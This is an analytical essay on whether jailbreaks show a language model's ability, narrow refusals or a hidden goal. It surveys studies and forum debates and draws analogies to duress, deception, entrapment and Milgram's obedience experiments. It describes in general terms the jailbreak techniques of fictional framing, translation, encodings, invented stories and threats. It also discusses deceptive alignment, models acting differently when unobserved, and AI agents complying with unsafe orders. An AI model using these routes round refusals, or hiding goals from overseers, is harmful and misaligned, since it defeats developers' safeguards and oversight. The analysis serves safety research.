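# What a successful jailbreak shows about a language model: ability or inclination

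## Jailbreaks, capabilities and propensities

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Users have traded jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Researchers agree that jailbreaks work but disagree about what a successful one shows about the model.

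A mild example shows the difficulty. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused, but it answered when they reworded the request. Suppose that, after a refusal like this, a user asks for a story in which one character explains the job to another, and the model writes a scene that names the right tools.

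There are at least three ways to read that scene. The ability reading is that the model could answer all along, and nobody had removed that ability. The hidden-goal reading is that the model has a harmful goal, which refusal training taught it to hide and the story revealed. The narrow-refusal reading is that the model does tend to refuse plain questions, but this tendency doesn't extend to stories.

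The ability reading doesn't quite compete with the other two. It explains how the model was able to answer, but not why it answered this time when it hadn't a minute earlier. The other two readings address that question, and both assume the model had some ability.

### How the knowledge gets in and why it stays

The knowledge comes from pretraining. In this stage, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. To predict text about saws well, a model has to learn something about what saws cut. Harmless pages about hardware and road signs together contain the answer, so the collection doesn't need to include a guide to vandalism. The model probably learns about dangerous subjects in much the same way, though the collection may also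 contain explicit instructions.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not especially inclined to answer questions, so the developer trains it further, first on sample dialogues and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters or another model score highly. Much of this training teaches the model to follow instructions, and another part, called refusal training, teaches it to decline harmful requests. Without refusal training, the result is a helpful-only model, which follows even harmful instructions. Testers can use it to see what the model can do without having to trick it.

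This training rewards the model for refusing, and the model can learn when to refuse without losing any of its knowledge about cutting steel. Removing that knowledge would also make the model less useful to a road worker replacing a damaged sign, who needs the same knowledge as a vandal.

Several recent papers suggest that safety training leaves much of a model's harmful capability in place. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) says that safety work that starts only after pretraining may change behaviour without changing the underlying capabilities very much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports a stronger claim by Jain and colleagues, who argued that safety training often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around abilities that remain. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) adds that ordinary adaptation of a model, with no bad intent,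 can undo the safety produced by training after pretraining. If harmless retraining brings harmful answers back, the model probably already had the harmful material and did not learn it from the retraining.

One experiment in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) separates knowledge from caution fairly well. The researchers attached a warning tag to unsafe text during pretraining for one model, and only during the later instruction training for another. Attacks succeeded against the second model about 30% of the time, almost four times as often as against the first. The paper concludes that safety measures added afterwards "do not amount to unlearning". But tagging leaves the unsafe text in the training data, so the more resistant model was trained on it too. The gap therefore seems to reflect how thoroughly the models learned caution rather than how much they knew. That fits the narrow-refusal reading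 at least as well as the ability reading.

### Two causes, as researchers saw them in 2023

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" is the starting point for most later work on why refusals fail. Its experiments are dated, since the main models it tested, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, are from spring 2023. But researchers still use the two causes it proposed, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

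Wei and colleagues called one of them competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims are usually compatible. An attacker looks for a request that makes them conflict. For example, an innocent-looking instruction about the form of the reply can make a refusal both disobedient and an unlikely continuation of the text, so the safety objective has to outweigh the other two. To check that the instructions caused the jailbreaks, the researchers reversed one set of them to encourage refusal instead of discouraging it. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answers to any prompt in the dataset.

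The other cause they proposed was mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model learns skills in areas where it was never trained to refuse. A common example is an unusual encoding, which a model may have learned to read during pretraining without seeing a harmful request written in it during safety training. In that case, the model understands such a request and responds without regard to safety. The stop sign story probably involves both causes, because the user gives an instruction to write fiction and refusal training may have dealt mostly with direct questions.

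The researchers tested the two ideas by building new attacks from them. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate searches for weaknesses). This is strong evidence that the refusals were narrow. It is weaker evidence of ability, because the researchers counted any on-topic reply as a success and did not score its accuracy, remarking only that the answers often appeared informative.

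They also predicted that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and so far that has held up. Davies (2025), writing for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier system the institute had examined could still be jailbroken. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Developers' effort seems to matter far more. Within half a year, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Jailbreaks also took around five hours for requests about biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. This thirtyfold difference suggests that developers strengthen refusals topic by topic.

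Still, the two causes remain a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent one and adds that the literature does not yet explain well why particular attacks get through. Nor do they exclude a hidden goal. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) writes the alternatives down in terms of mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. Let H be the safety goal that people intended, A the goal that the model acquired, B its behaviour, and O whether the model takes itself to be under observation. If the model learned its safety goal badly, I(H; A) is low: the intention is a poor guide to what the training produced. If the model conceals a goal, the inequality to look for is

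I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O ≈ 0),

meaning that behaviour says little about the real goal while the model takes itself to be watched, and a great deal once it does not.

So the hidden-goal reading makes a separate prediction, that whether the model thinks it is being observed should matter more than how unfamiliar the request is. A single jailbreak rarely tests this, because a fictional frame, for example, makes the request unfamiliar and may also suggest that nothing real is at stake and nobody is checking.

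Narrowness is easier to measure. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, puts a model under pressure in a task and offers it a tool that it should not use. In one condition the tool's name reveals the harm, such as "use_fake_data", and in another the name is neutral, such as "use_synthetic_data". The company treats the increase in misuse under the neutral name as a measure of shallow safety. If the increase is large, the model was avoiding the tool because of its name.

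### Capability, propensity and goal

The three readings depend on three terms that people confuse in everyday speech. A capability is what a model can do when someone directs it and helps it do its best. A propensity is what a model tends to do across a stated range of situations when it could do otherwise. A goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour steers towards across varied situations, including ones where nobody asks for it.

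Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard model from the theory of testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the system, b the difficulty of the task, and a how sharply success sets in as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. With a propensity there can be too much as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

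P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. In the paper's example, a system that prefers red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red leads it to pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still pick the right one.

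Refusal can also be too weak or too strong, so that a model either helps the vandal or turns away the road worker. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four such tendencies. The strengths they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. They used easy questions so that a lack of ability would not be mistaken for a tendency. They criticise existing tests for often failing to separate propensity from capability or from a refusal mechanism.

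That complaint applies to jailbreaks. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, makes a parallel point about truthfulness, which requires both knowledge and a tendency to report it honestly. A model can become more truthful just by knowing more. Similarly, a newer model that gives more harmful answers when jailbroken may just know more chemistry and be no more inclined to do harm than the one before it.

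A system can have a capability, a propensity or a goal without the other two. CeSIA describes a model that can write malicious code when explicitly directed to but otherwise never does. It has the capability, but no tendency to use it and no goal that the code would serve. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI providers counts hallucination, the habit of stating falsehoods fluently, as a propensity. Inventing a citation takes no special skill and need not serve any goal. A weak chess program has the goal of reaching checkmate but lacks the capability to beat a decent player. It also has no fixed tendency to attack or defend, because it always picks the move that its shallow search rates as best for that goal.

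### What depends on the reading

Developers sort harms partly by whose intention is at fault. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model as a tool. In misalignment, the model's own goals or propensities differ from what its developers intended. Either can occur without the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a future system well aligned with human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk. Competing objectives are a small-scale version of this problem, because attackers exploit the same readiness to follow instructions that makes a model useful.

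If a jailbreak matters because it shows what a model can do, the problem is misuse, and the remedy is to keep people from using the ability or to remove it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describe its plan for doing this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The laboratory first tests whether the model has a dangerous capability when nothing restrains it. If it does, the laboratory adds safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, monitoring users and limiting access to vetted customers. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better, but they call this technically elusive and warn that it may damage legitimate uses. Experiments with filtering the pretraining data have had some success.

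On the hidden-goal reading, the developer has to change what the model aims at. Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training, so that the developer rewards good conduct and not the appearance of it. In case this fails, they also propose controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Patching each jailbreak as it turns up would be a poor response and possibly a harmful one. They caution that if a developer trains a model against the monitor that catches its bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour. A model with a harmful goal could also act on it with no attacker present, so a developer would have to look at how often the model causes harm on ordinary inputs (the default rate) as well as on inputs built to cause harm (the elicited rate).

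On the narrow-refusal reading, the model's tendency to refuse has to extend as far as its abilities, but its aims don't have to change. Wei and colleagues called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the underlying model, and more recent work tries to achieve this by starting earlier in training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* uses the term "native safety" for caution that a model acquires during pretraining and keeps through later fine-tuning. Such caution would do little about a concealed goal, and the model would still know how to cut down a stop sign.

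## The argument over whether jailbreaks show misalignment

The most direct case for reading jailbreaks as misalignment is Jérémy Andréoletti's short post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, published on 16 February 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk. Andréoletti treats the history of jailbreaking as a test between two views. The first is that training is liable to produce inner misalignment, in which a model behaves well during training but pursues some other objective, and the difference shows when conditions change. The second, alignment by default, is that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because those values appear throughout the text they learn from. Andréoletti attributes versions of this second view to the AI researchers Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike.

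### From a simple rule to a learned proxy

The argument has four steps.

1. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple, it is common in the training data, and developers train models on it heavily.
2. Models seem to know the rule, even while they are breaking it.
3. They break it anyway when an attacker makes cheap changes to the wording, such as a translation or an unusual file format.
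4. So they learned proxies for the rule, meaning narrower patterns that produce the right refusals on the training examples and fail elsewhere.

Andréoletti limits his argument to requests that nobody could misread, such as one for a nerve agent recipe or for help with hacking a hospital. The limit matters because a chemistry teacher and a poisoner can ask the same question, so the rule isn't simple in general. He adds that no human rater marked a nerve agent recipe as a good answer, so the training signal was correct, and that companies have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to stop jailbreaks. He argues that if alignment by default works anywhere, it should work for these requests.

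He calls the failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a robustness failure in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. It can happen even when the developer specified the right goal, unlike goal misspecification, where the training objective itself fails to capture what people wanted.

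*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the standard example, a video game in which an agent gets a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still goes to the end.

The word "competently" matters in the definition. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that merely acted incompetently would show capability misgeneralization, which is probably less worrying. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose skills broke down along with its goals.

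Researchers had applied this diagnosis to harmful answers before Andréoletti did. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues conjectured that it explained why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. Its developers had not intended this. The example was explicitly speculative, and the model answered the questions without a jailbreak.

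The first premise is less secure than it looks. Developers may train heavily on the rule, but they also reward the model for following instructions, one of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. When a harmful request comes in a strange format, the training as a whole may have encouraged both refusing and complying, so some of the fault could lie in what developers rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for both causes together, since a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then also generalize badly.

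The third premise is becoming less accurate. Some jailbreaks still take only a simple change of wording, but some of the models that Davies described took hours to jailbreak. Andréoletti writes in a footnote that even if developers solved jailbreaks, success after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy. That seems fair, since he is arguing that alignment isn't easy, and developers had to do a great deal of work to make models this resistant.

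The second premise matters most, because Andréoletti uses it to reject the view that jailbreaks are merely a failure of adversarial robustness, the tendency of machine learning systems to go wrong on inputs that an opponent has designed. He replies that this doesn't fit models that appear to know the rule and break it anyway. But a model may "know" the rule only in the sense that it can classify a request as harmful when asked, and still not register the harm while decoding the same request from an odd format. The failure then looks more like one of capability, because the model can still answer the request but no longer recognises what it is answering. Only measurements inside the model can settle whether it registers the harm while answering, and the result may differ between jailbreaks.

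### Misuse by users, control by users

Many people reject the argument at the outset because they consider a jailbreak a case of misuse. They attribute the bad intention to the user, who wanted the harmful text and designed an input to get it. Noosphere89, a LessWrong commenter, makes this point in a discussion under Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak and that the AI is not jailbreaking itself.

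The 2026 paper *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* gives this view some support by separating alignment with human values from restricting what a model can do. Developers can restrict a model through its training data, its learning process or the system around it, for example with filters on inputs and outputs. If refusing to explain nerve agents is a form of capability control, a jailbreak shows that a restriction failed and shows little about the model's values. But the paper lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a method of capability control, and developers also use it to teach values. A refusal that a jailbreak overcomes could therefore have come from either capability control or alignment.

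The main reply to the misuse objection is that alignment should be judged by the developer's intentions rather than the attacker's. Sam Marks, commenting under the same post by Byrnes, writes that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever the input. Because a little adversarial pressure is enough to produce such text, he argues, the developer failed at alignment, though he grants that the attacker succeeded at it. He suggests that this happens because models keep drives from pretraining, such as a drive to produce plausible web text, and that removing unwanted drives is part of alignment.

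This reply works for the developer's intentions, which the usual definition of misalignment refers to, but it doesn't answer the observation that the harm still needed a person who wanted it. That observation has exceptions. In February 2023 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, and users reported that it threatened them with blackmail and declared its love for them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, note that users can coax a system into an unintended part deliberately or unwittingly. A user who did so unwittingly hasn't misused the system, so at least some of the Bing conversations fall outside the misuse objection.

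Pope and Belrose went further than the misuse objection in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes reports as arguing that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1%. In a passage that Marks quotes, they say it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". The idea seems to be that the developer steers the model with training, the user steers it with a prompt, and the model follows whoever steered it last, so it is always under human control.

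Marks says that he does not really understand the point, and he answers it with his remark about the developer's failure. Mikhail Samin responded differently in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (December 2023). He agreed that some people argue from jailbreaks that AI is uncontrollable, but denied that the community worried about existential risk does so. A little over two years later, Andréoletti published a version of that argument on the community's main forum.

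Pope and Belrose can be right about steering and Andréoletti right about the rule. A model that yields to the latest prompt is easy to steer, and for the same reason it is bad at keeping to a rule that the user wants it to break. Which of these matters more depends on what one fears. A stranger's ability to redirect the model with a paragraph of text should mildly reassure someone who fears an AI with its own plans, but not someone who fears misuse by people. The reassurance is only mild because a model with its own plans might also go along with requests that don't interfere with those plans.

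### False stories

Other jailbreaks work by persuasion. The user describes special circumstances in which the forbidden answer would do no harm, or would do some good. In the comments under Andréoletti's post, one critic argues that the model's decision in such a case is morally reasonable given what it believes. Because the user lied and the model couldn't check, the critic sees the assistant as "a sucker" whose values are intact. Another commenter compares this to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet in what he believes is a simulation.

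A jailbreak can come close to ordinary argument. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a conversation in which a researcher asked Claude to act out losing its mental stability completely. Claude objected that this could be risky for people it talked to afterwards and might affect its own integrity. The researcher answered that nothing would follow from the role-play because the instance playing the role would cease to exist when the conversation ended, and Claude went ahead. The paper concludes that "jailbreak" isn't quite the right term, because a reasoned argument had persuaded Claude. That argument wasn't obviously false, although the conversation did have at least one consequence, because part of it was published.

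Andréoletti answers all of these arguments by returning to the second premise, that the models recognise the rule and break it. A commenter who agrees with him says we would call a person unethical if he let someone talk him into a murder while fully aware that it was wrong. The commenter also doubts that most jailbreaks give the model a false belief. A request for a nerve agent recipe is still plainly the same request when translated into another language, and some machine-generated jailbreaks look like gibberish and contain no story.

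The critic's reply, probably the best point in the exchange, is that an invented reason why an answer would do no harm should make no difference to a model that gives harm no weight. When a jailbreak succeeds by inventing special circumstances, that is therefore some evidence that the model did learn a moral rule and applied it to false facts.

The same critic, however, points out that carefully tuned jailbreaks tend to become much less effective when someone paraphrases them. A paraphrase keeps the story and its moral logic, so if it fails, the original must have depended partly on its exact wording. The critic also expects a superintelligent system to see through such stories, which would mean that current models fall for them only because they are not yet capable enough. So far, Davies's figures show only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

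The deception objection applies to jailbreaks that rely on false stories, but nobody in the exchange knew what share of real jailbreaks do. The critic pointed out that existing collections of jailbreaks could answer the question. Where the objection applies, a harmful answer doesn't show that the model never learned the rule. The objection has little bearing on jailbreaks that use translations or file formats, which are the cases Andréoletti relies on most.

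### Which character answered

A more radical objection is that a jailbreak doesn't test the assistant's values at all, because it can make the model answer as a different persona, meaning a character whose manner and apparent values the text expresses. The same critic in the comments argues that the idea of inner misalignment assumes a single agent, whereas a language model can simulate many. Some jailbreaks explicitly tell the model to be someone else, and others shift the character gradually over a long conversation. The helpful and harmless assistant may be well aligned but no longer be the one answering. On this view, asking whether the model as a whole is aligned is a category error, because only individual personas can be aligned or misaligned.

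Shanahan and colleagues had set out a careful version of this in 2023. They distinguish the simulator, which is the trained model together with the process that draws text from it, from the simulacra, the characters it can produce. They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They think the model similarly holds open a range of possible characters, which the conversation narrows.

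"Role play with large language models" argues that an abusive reply to a jailbreak shows that the underlying model learned from text covering all sorts of human behaviour and can play nasty characters. In the paper's view, the reply is not evidence of an entity with its own agenda. The paper describes these systems as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice for a jailbreak to uncover.

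Their paper deals mainly with raw models before any reinforcement learning, so it can't establish what is true of assistants that have since had a lot of it. But the general picture is still in use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced a piece on the "persona selection model", which discusses the view that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story.

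Andréoletti replied to the persona objection. He accepted that alignment is better thought of as a property of agents, and that a persona has more of an agent's coherence than the underlying model does, but he said that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. He then restated alignment by default in the critic's terms, as two predictions. The first is that it is easy to train an aligned persona. The second is that it is easy to make this persona so dominant that practically no other appears, even under realistic attack. He counted jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second prediction and, because some work without any change of character, as weak evidence against the first. The critic agreed that the second prediction is rather false, and pointed to research by Christina Lu and colleagues on keeping the default persona stable.

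So on safety the two sides ended up fairly close together. A dangerous recipe, for example, is equally dangerous whichever character the model plays when giving it. Shanahan and colleagues had already conceded much the same. They write that when role play has real effects, through a user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot".

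The persona objection still has some force on the question of what a jailbreak shows, but it needs an independent way to tell which persona produced an output. Without one, its defenders could attribute every bad output to another character, and no output could count against the assistant. The objection also leaves open how bad the other character is and how long it persists. Another commenter under Andréoletti's post raises those questions and suggests that jailbreaks show alignment is imperfect, so the real issue is how perfect it has to be.

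### An unlearned rule and a harmful goal

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the claim that the model did not learn the rule its developers intended with the claim that it learned a harmful goal. "Inner misalignment" can refer to either. Andréoletti's post makes the two easy to confuse because it opens with models that secretly pursue other objectives, then offers evidence about a failure to learn the intended rule.

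A comparison of probabilities shows how differently the evidence bears on the two. Let J be the observation that a model refuses a plainly harmful request and then answers it when someone rewords it. Let R be the hypothesis that the model learned the intended rule, and G the hypothesis that it has a harmful goal. The strength of J as evidence depends on the ratios

P(J | not R) / P(J | R) and P(J | G) / P(J | not G).

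The first ratio is large because a model that had learned the rule would refuse the reworded request too, unless the new wording deceived it or hid the harm. The second ratio is probably close to 1 because narrow refusals are enough to make J likely whether or not the model has a harmful goal.

The coin game supports the same conclusion. When the coin is not at the end of the level, the agent's goal is visible because it heads for the same place in level after level without being told to. A jailbroken model does what the user asks. The role play or odd format that extracts a dangerous recipe would also extract a harmless one if the user changed the request. If the model is showing any goal, it seems to be that of following instructions, which *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* names as one that may override a badly learned safety goal. That would be enough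 for goal misgeneralization as Shah, Varma and colleagues define it, since their definition requires an undesired goal but not a malicious one. It would not be enough for a goal in the stricter sense of an outcome that the model steers towards unprompted, because a jailbreak always involves a request.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* suggests that sufficiently capable systems are functionally misaligned if they behave as though their goals had misgeneralized, whatever their internal representations look like. This is a reason to care less about this distinction, and a good reason to take the missing rule seriously in a system that can act in the world. But even a purely functional definition has to separate a model that does harm on request from one that seeks harm out, because the two behave differently.

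The remedies also differ. If a model learned too narrow a rule, more varied training might widen it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that measures which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the model has learned the wrong goal. The likely reason is that they could help the model pursue that goal in more situations.

The closest thing to an argument that jailbreaks reveal a harmful goal is that the model may be concealing one. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* calls a successful jailbreak a strong candidate for deceptive alignment, which corresponds to the hidden-goal reading, because the prompt may change whether the model thinks it is being watched. The paper cites Needham and colleagues, who found that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use with high accuracy. Concealment requires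 this ability, but a model can have it without having anything to hide. To show concealment, an experimenter would have to keep the request the same and change only the signs of observation. Most of the attacks on Andréoletti's list change the request and leave the signs of observation the same. For example, translating a request into another language has worked as a jailbreak, though it gives the model no reason to think that nobody is watching.

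## Comparisons with coerced, deceived and entrapped people

The commenters under Andréoletti's post compared the jailbroken model both to someone who agrees to a murder that he knows is wrong and to a boy who destroys a planet in what he believes is a simulation. Almost everyone would condemn the murderer and excuse the boy, so the verdict on the model depends largely on which comparison is chosen. Courts, philosophers and psychologists have long studied what an act shows about a person who did it under pressure or by mistake. Their conclusions depend on particular features of the human cases that many jailbreaks lack.

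### Duress

If a bank clerk opens the safe at gunpoint, nobody concludes that she is a thief. She acted under what lawyers call duress. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text on which many American states have based their criminal law, excuses someone who gives in to a threat of force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" could not have resisted. English courts, however, never accept duress as a defence to murder.

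The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", distinguished threats from offers by what happens to someone who says no. Turning down an offer leaves a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been, but defying a threat does. A threat therefore raises the cost of refusing without changing what the person values. Let h be how strongly the clerk objects to an act, g what she would gain from it, and t the penalty for refusing. Without a threat she refuses if h > g. With one, she refuses only if h > g + t. If she turns away a polite stranger but opens the safe for a gunman, then

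g < h < g + t.

She objects to helping a thief, but her fear for her life is stronger. Her objection is equally strong in both cases, so observers think no worse of her.

Most jailbreaks don't make refusing any worse for the model. For example, a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. Refusing has the same consequences in both languages, so duress doesn't excuse the answer, and an objection of fixed strength can't explain both responses. Either the strength of the model's objection varies with the language, or the model didn't recognize that the request was the same.

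Jailbreaks that contain threats are the closest match to coercion. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models multiple-choice decisions from hospital work, with safe and unsafe options, and in one condition warned them that refusing would affect their evaluation. With no pressure and no safety reminder, the models chose an unsafe option 14.3% of the time. An order from a superior raised this to 16.0%, and the threat had a smaller effect than the order.

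Even when a jailbreak uses a threat, the comparison with a coerced person is loose. The model keeps no memory of the conversation, nobody carries out the penalty, and it is unclear whether a model has anything to lose. The threat may work only because threatened people in the training text often give in.

### Deception about the facts

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person who acts without knowing the circumstances does not act willingly, and he took later regret as the sign that the act went against their will. Criminal courts similarly don't treat someone as a thief if she takes another person's umbrella believing it is her own, though she may have been careless.

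Observers often infer that a deceived person was careless. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported an experiment in which a stranger telephoned hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor, and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to do it. Few people would call the nurses malicious, but they could have checked who was calling.

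Jailbreaks that tell a false story resemble the deception of a person, and the model's defenders say that it was merely deceived. A model usually can't check the story, but this is a weaker excuse than it seems, because a careful person who couldn't check would consider how much damage would follow if the story were false. They would want better evidence before handing over a nerve agent recipe than before recommending a saw. A model's position also differs from that of a nurse answering one caller, because the model responds in much the same way to everyone who sends the same story. Believing the story therefore amounts to a policy towards all of them, including the liars.

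Aristotle's test of regret is easier to apply to a model than to a person. A tester can send the request with the invented story, then send both again in a new conversation with a note that the story is false. If the model answers both times, a false belief probably didn't cause the answer. A nurse can't be retested this way because she would remember the first call.

### Entrapment

Joseph Sherman met a government informer at a doctor's office, where both were apparently seeking treatment for drug addiction. The informer said that his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman to find him drugs. Sherman gave in only after repeated requests. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren distinguished between "the trap for the unwary innocent and the trap for the unwary criminal". The difference depended on predisposition, or whether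 the defendant was ready to commit the crime before the government suggested it. The prosecution cited two earlier drug convictions, but these were nine and five years old. Agents had found no drugs in Sherman's flat, and there was no sign that he had made a profit.

*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) made the test stricter. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought magazines with photographs of nude boys when this was legal. After Congress changed the law, government agents posing as several organisations and a pen friend wrote to him for more than two years, until he ordered something illegal. The Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors had to show he was predisposed to break the law before the agents first approached him. His willingness at the end didn't count, because the agents' letters might have produced it.

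The jailbreak that resembles this kind of entrapment is a long conversation that starts with harmless requests and escalates. Under the rule in *Jacobson*, a model's compliance at the end of such a conversation would be weak evidence of its propensity at the start. Courts have to infer predisposition from old convictions and searches of people's homes, but a tester can open a new conversation and make the harmful request directly. Nothing carries over from the earlier conversation, whereas by the time of his trial nobody could test Jacobson as he had been before the letters began.

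In *Sherman*, Justice Felix Frankfurter and three colleagues preferred a different test, under which a court considers whether the police's conduct would have induced people who normally avoid crime to commit the offense. The equivalent for a model would be to check whether the same prompt also works on other models. Davies found that testers could jailbreak every frontier system they examined, so a successful jailbreak of one does little to distinguish it from the others.

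A finding of entrapment, however, means that prosecutors failed to prove a predisposition, which does not establish that the defendant has a good character. Frankfurter's test is also partly meant to stop the state from manufacturing crimes. That concern for fairness to the defendant has no obvious counterpart when a company is deciding whether its product is safe.

### Obedience to authority

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale are the best-known evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things when someone in charge tells them to. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the version he published in 1963. Forty men aged 20 to 50 believed they were helping with a study of learning. Each was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, at a rising voltage. The other man was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, the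 experimenter told him the experiment required him to continue.

All 40 participants went as far as 300 volts. Fourteen stopped after that, and the other 26 (65%) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Milgram suggested that obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct".

Most of the men in Milgram's obedience experiment gave the last shock, so giving it is poor evidence that a man was a sadist. Obedience also depended heavily on the situation. In a later version the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of the participants obeyed to the end.

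Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2020 and found that participants who thought the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Robbins argues in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that it also matters whether the men still believed that a legitimate learning experiment justified the shocks. If they did, they were partly deceived as well as obedient, and the 65% figure overstates how many people will knowingly torture a stranger on request.

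Jailbreaks that claim official permission or quote an expert are a natural parallel to Milgram's experiment, which researchers have also run on models directly. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had a language model play the participants, and 75 of 100 simulated people went to the end. That model is long out of date. Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described a newer attempt in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team ran the scenario 80 times with AI agents based on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, and 79% of the runs reached 450 volts. When asked afterwards, the agents rated higher voltages as less moral than lower ones.

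Ben-Zion concludes that the agents understood right from wrong and obeyed anyway, which is more than his results show. When a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine it was human, so some runs may show how a model thinks a person in Milgram's laboratory would behave. The moral ratings came later, and they don't establish that anything in the agent opposed giving the shocks while it gave them. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, and those signs of conflict are much of the reason people are reluctant to call the participants cruel.

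The hospital study by Omar and colleagues also raises doubts about whether authority explains models' behavior. An order from a superior raised the rate of unsafe choices by only 1.7 percentage points compared with no pressure. A short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe cut the rate under authority from 16.0% to 9.6%. Developers train models to carry out instructions from anyone who types them, so a model may comply without an authority figure.

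### Hypnosis

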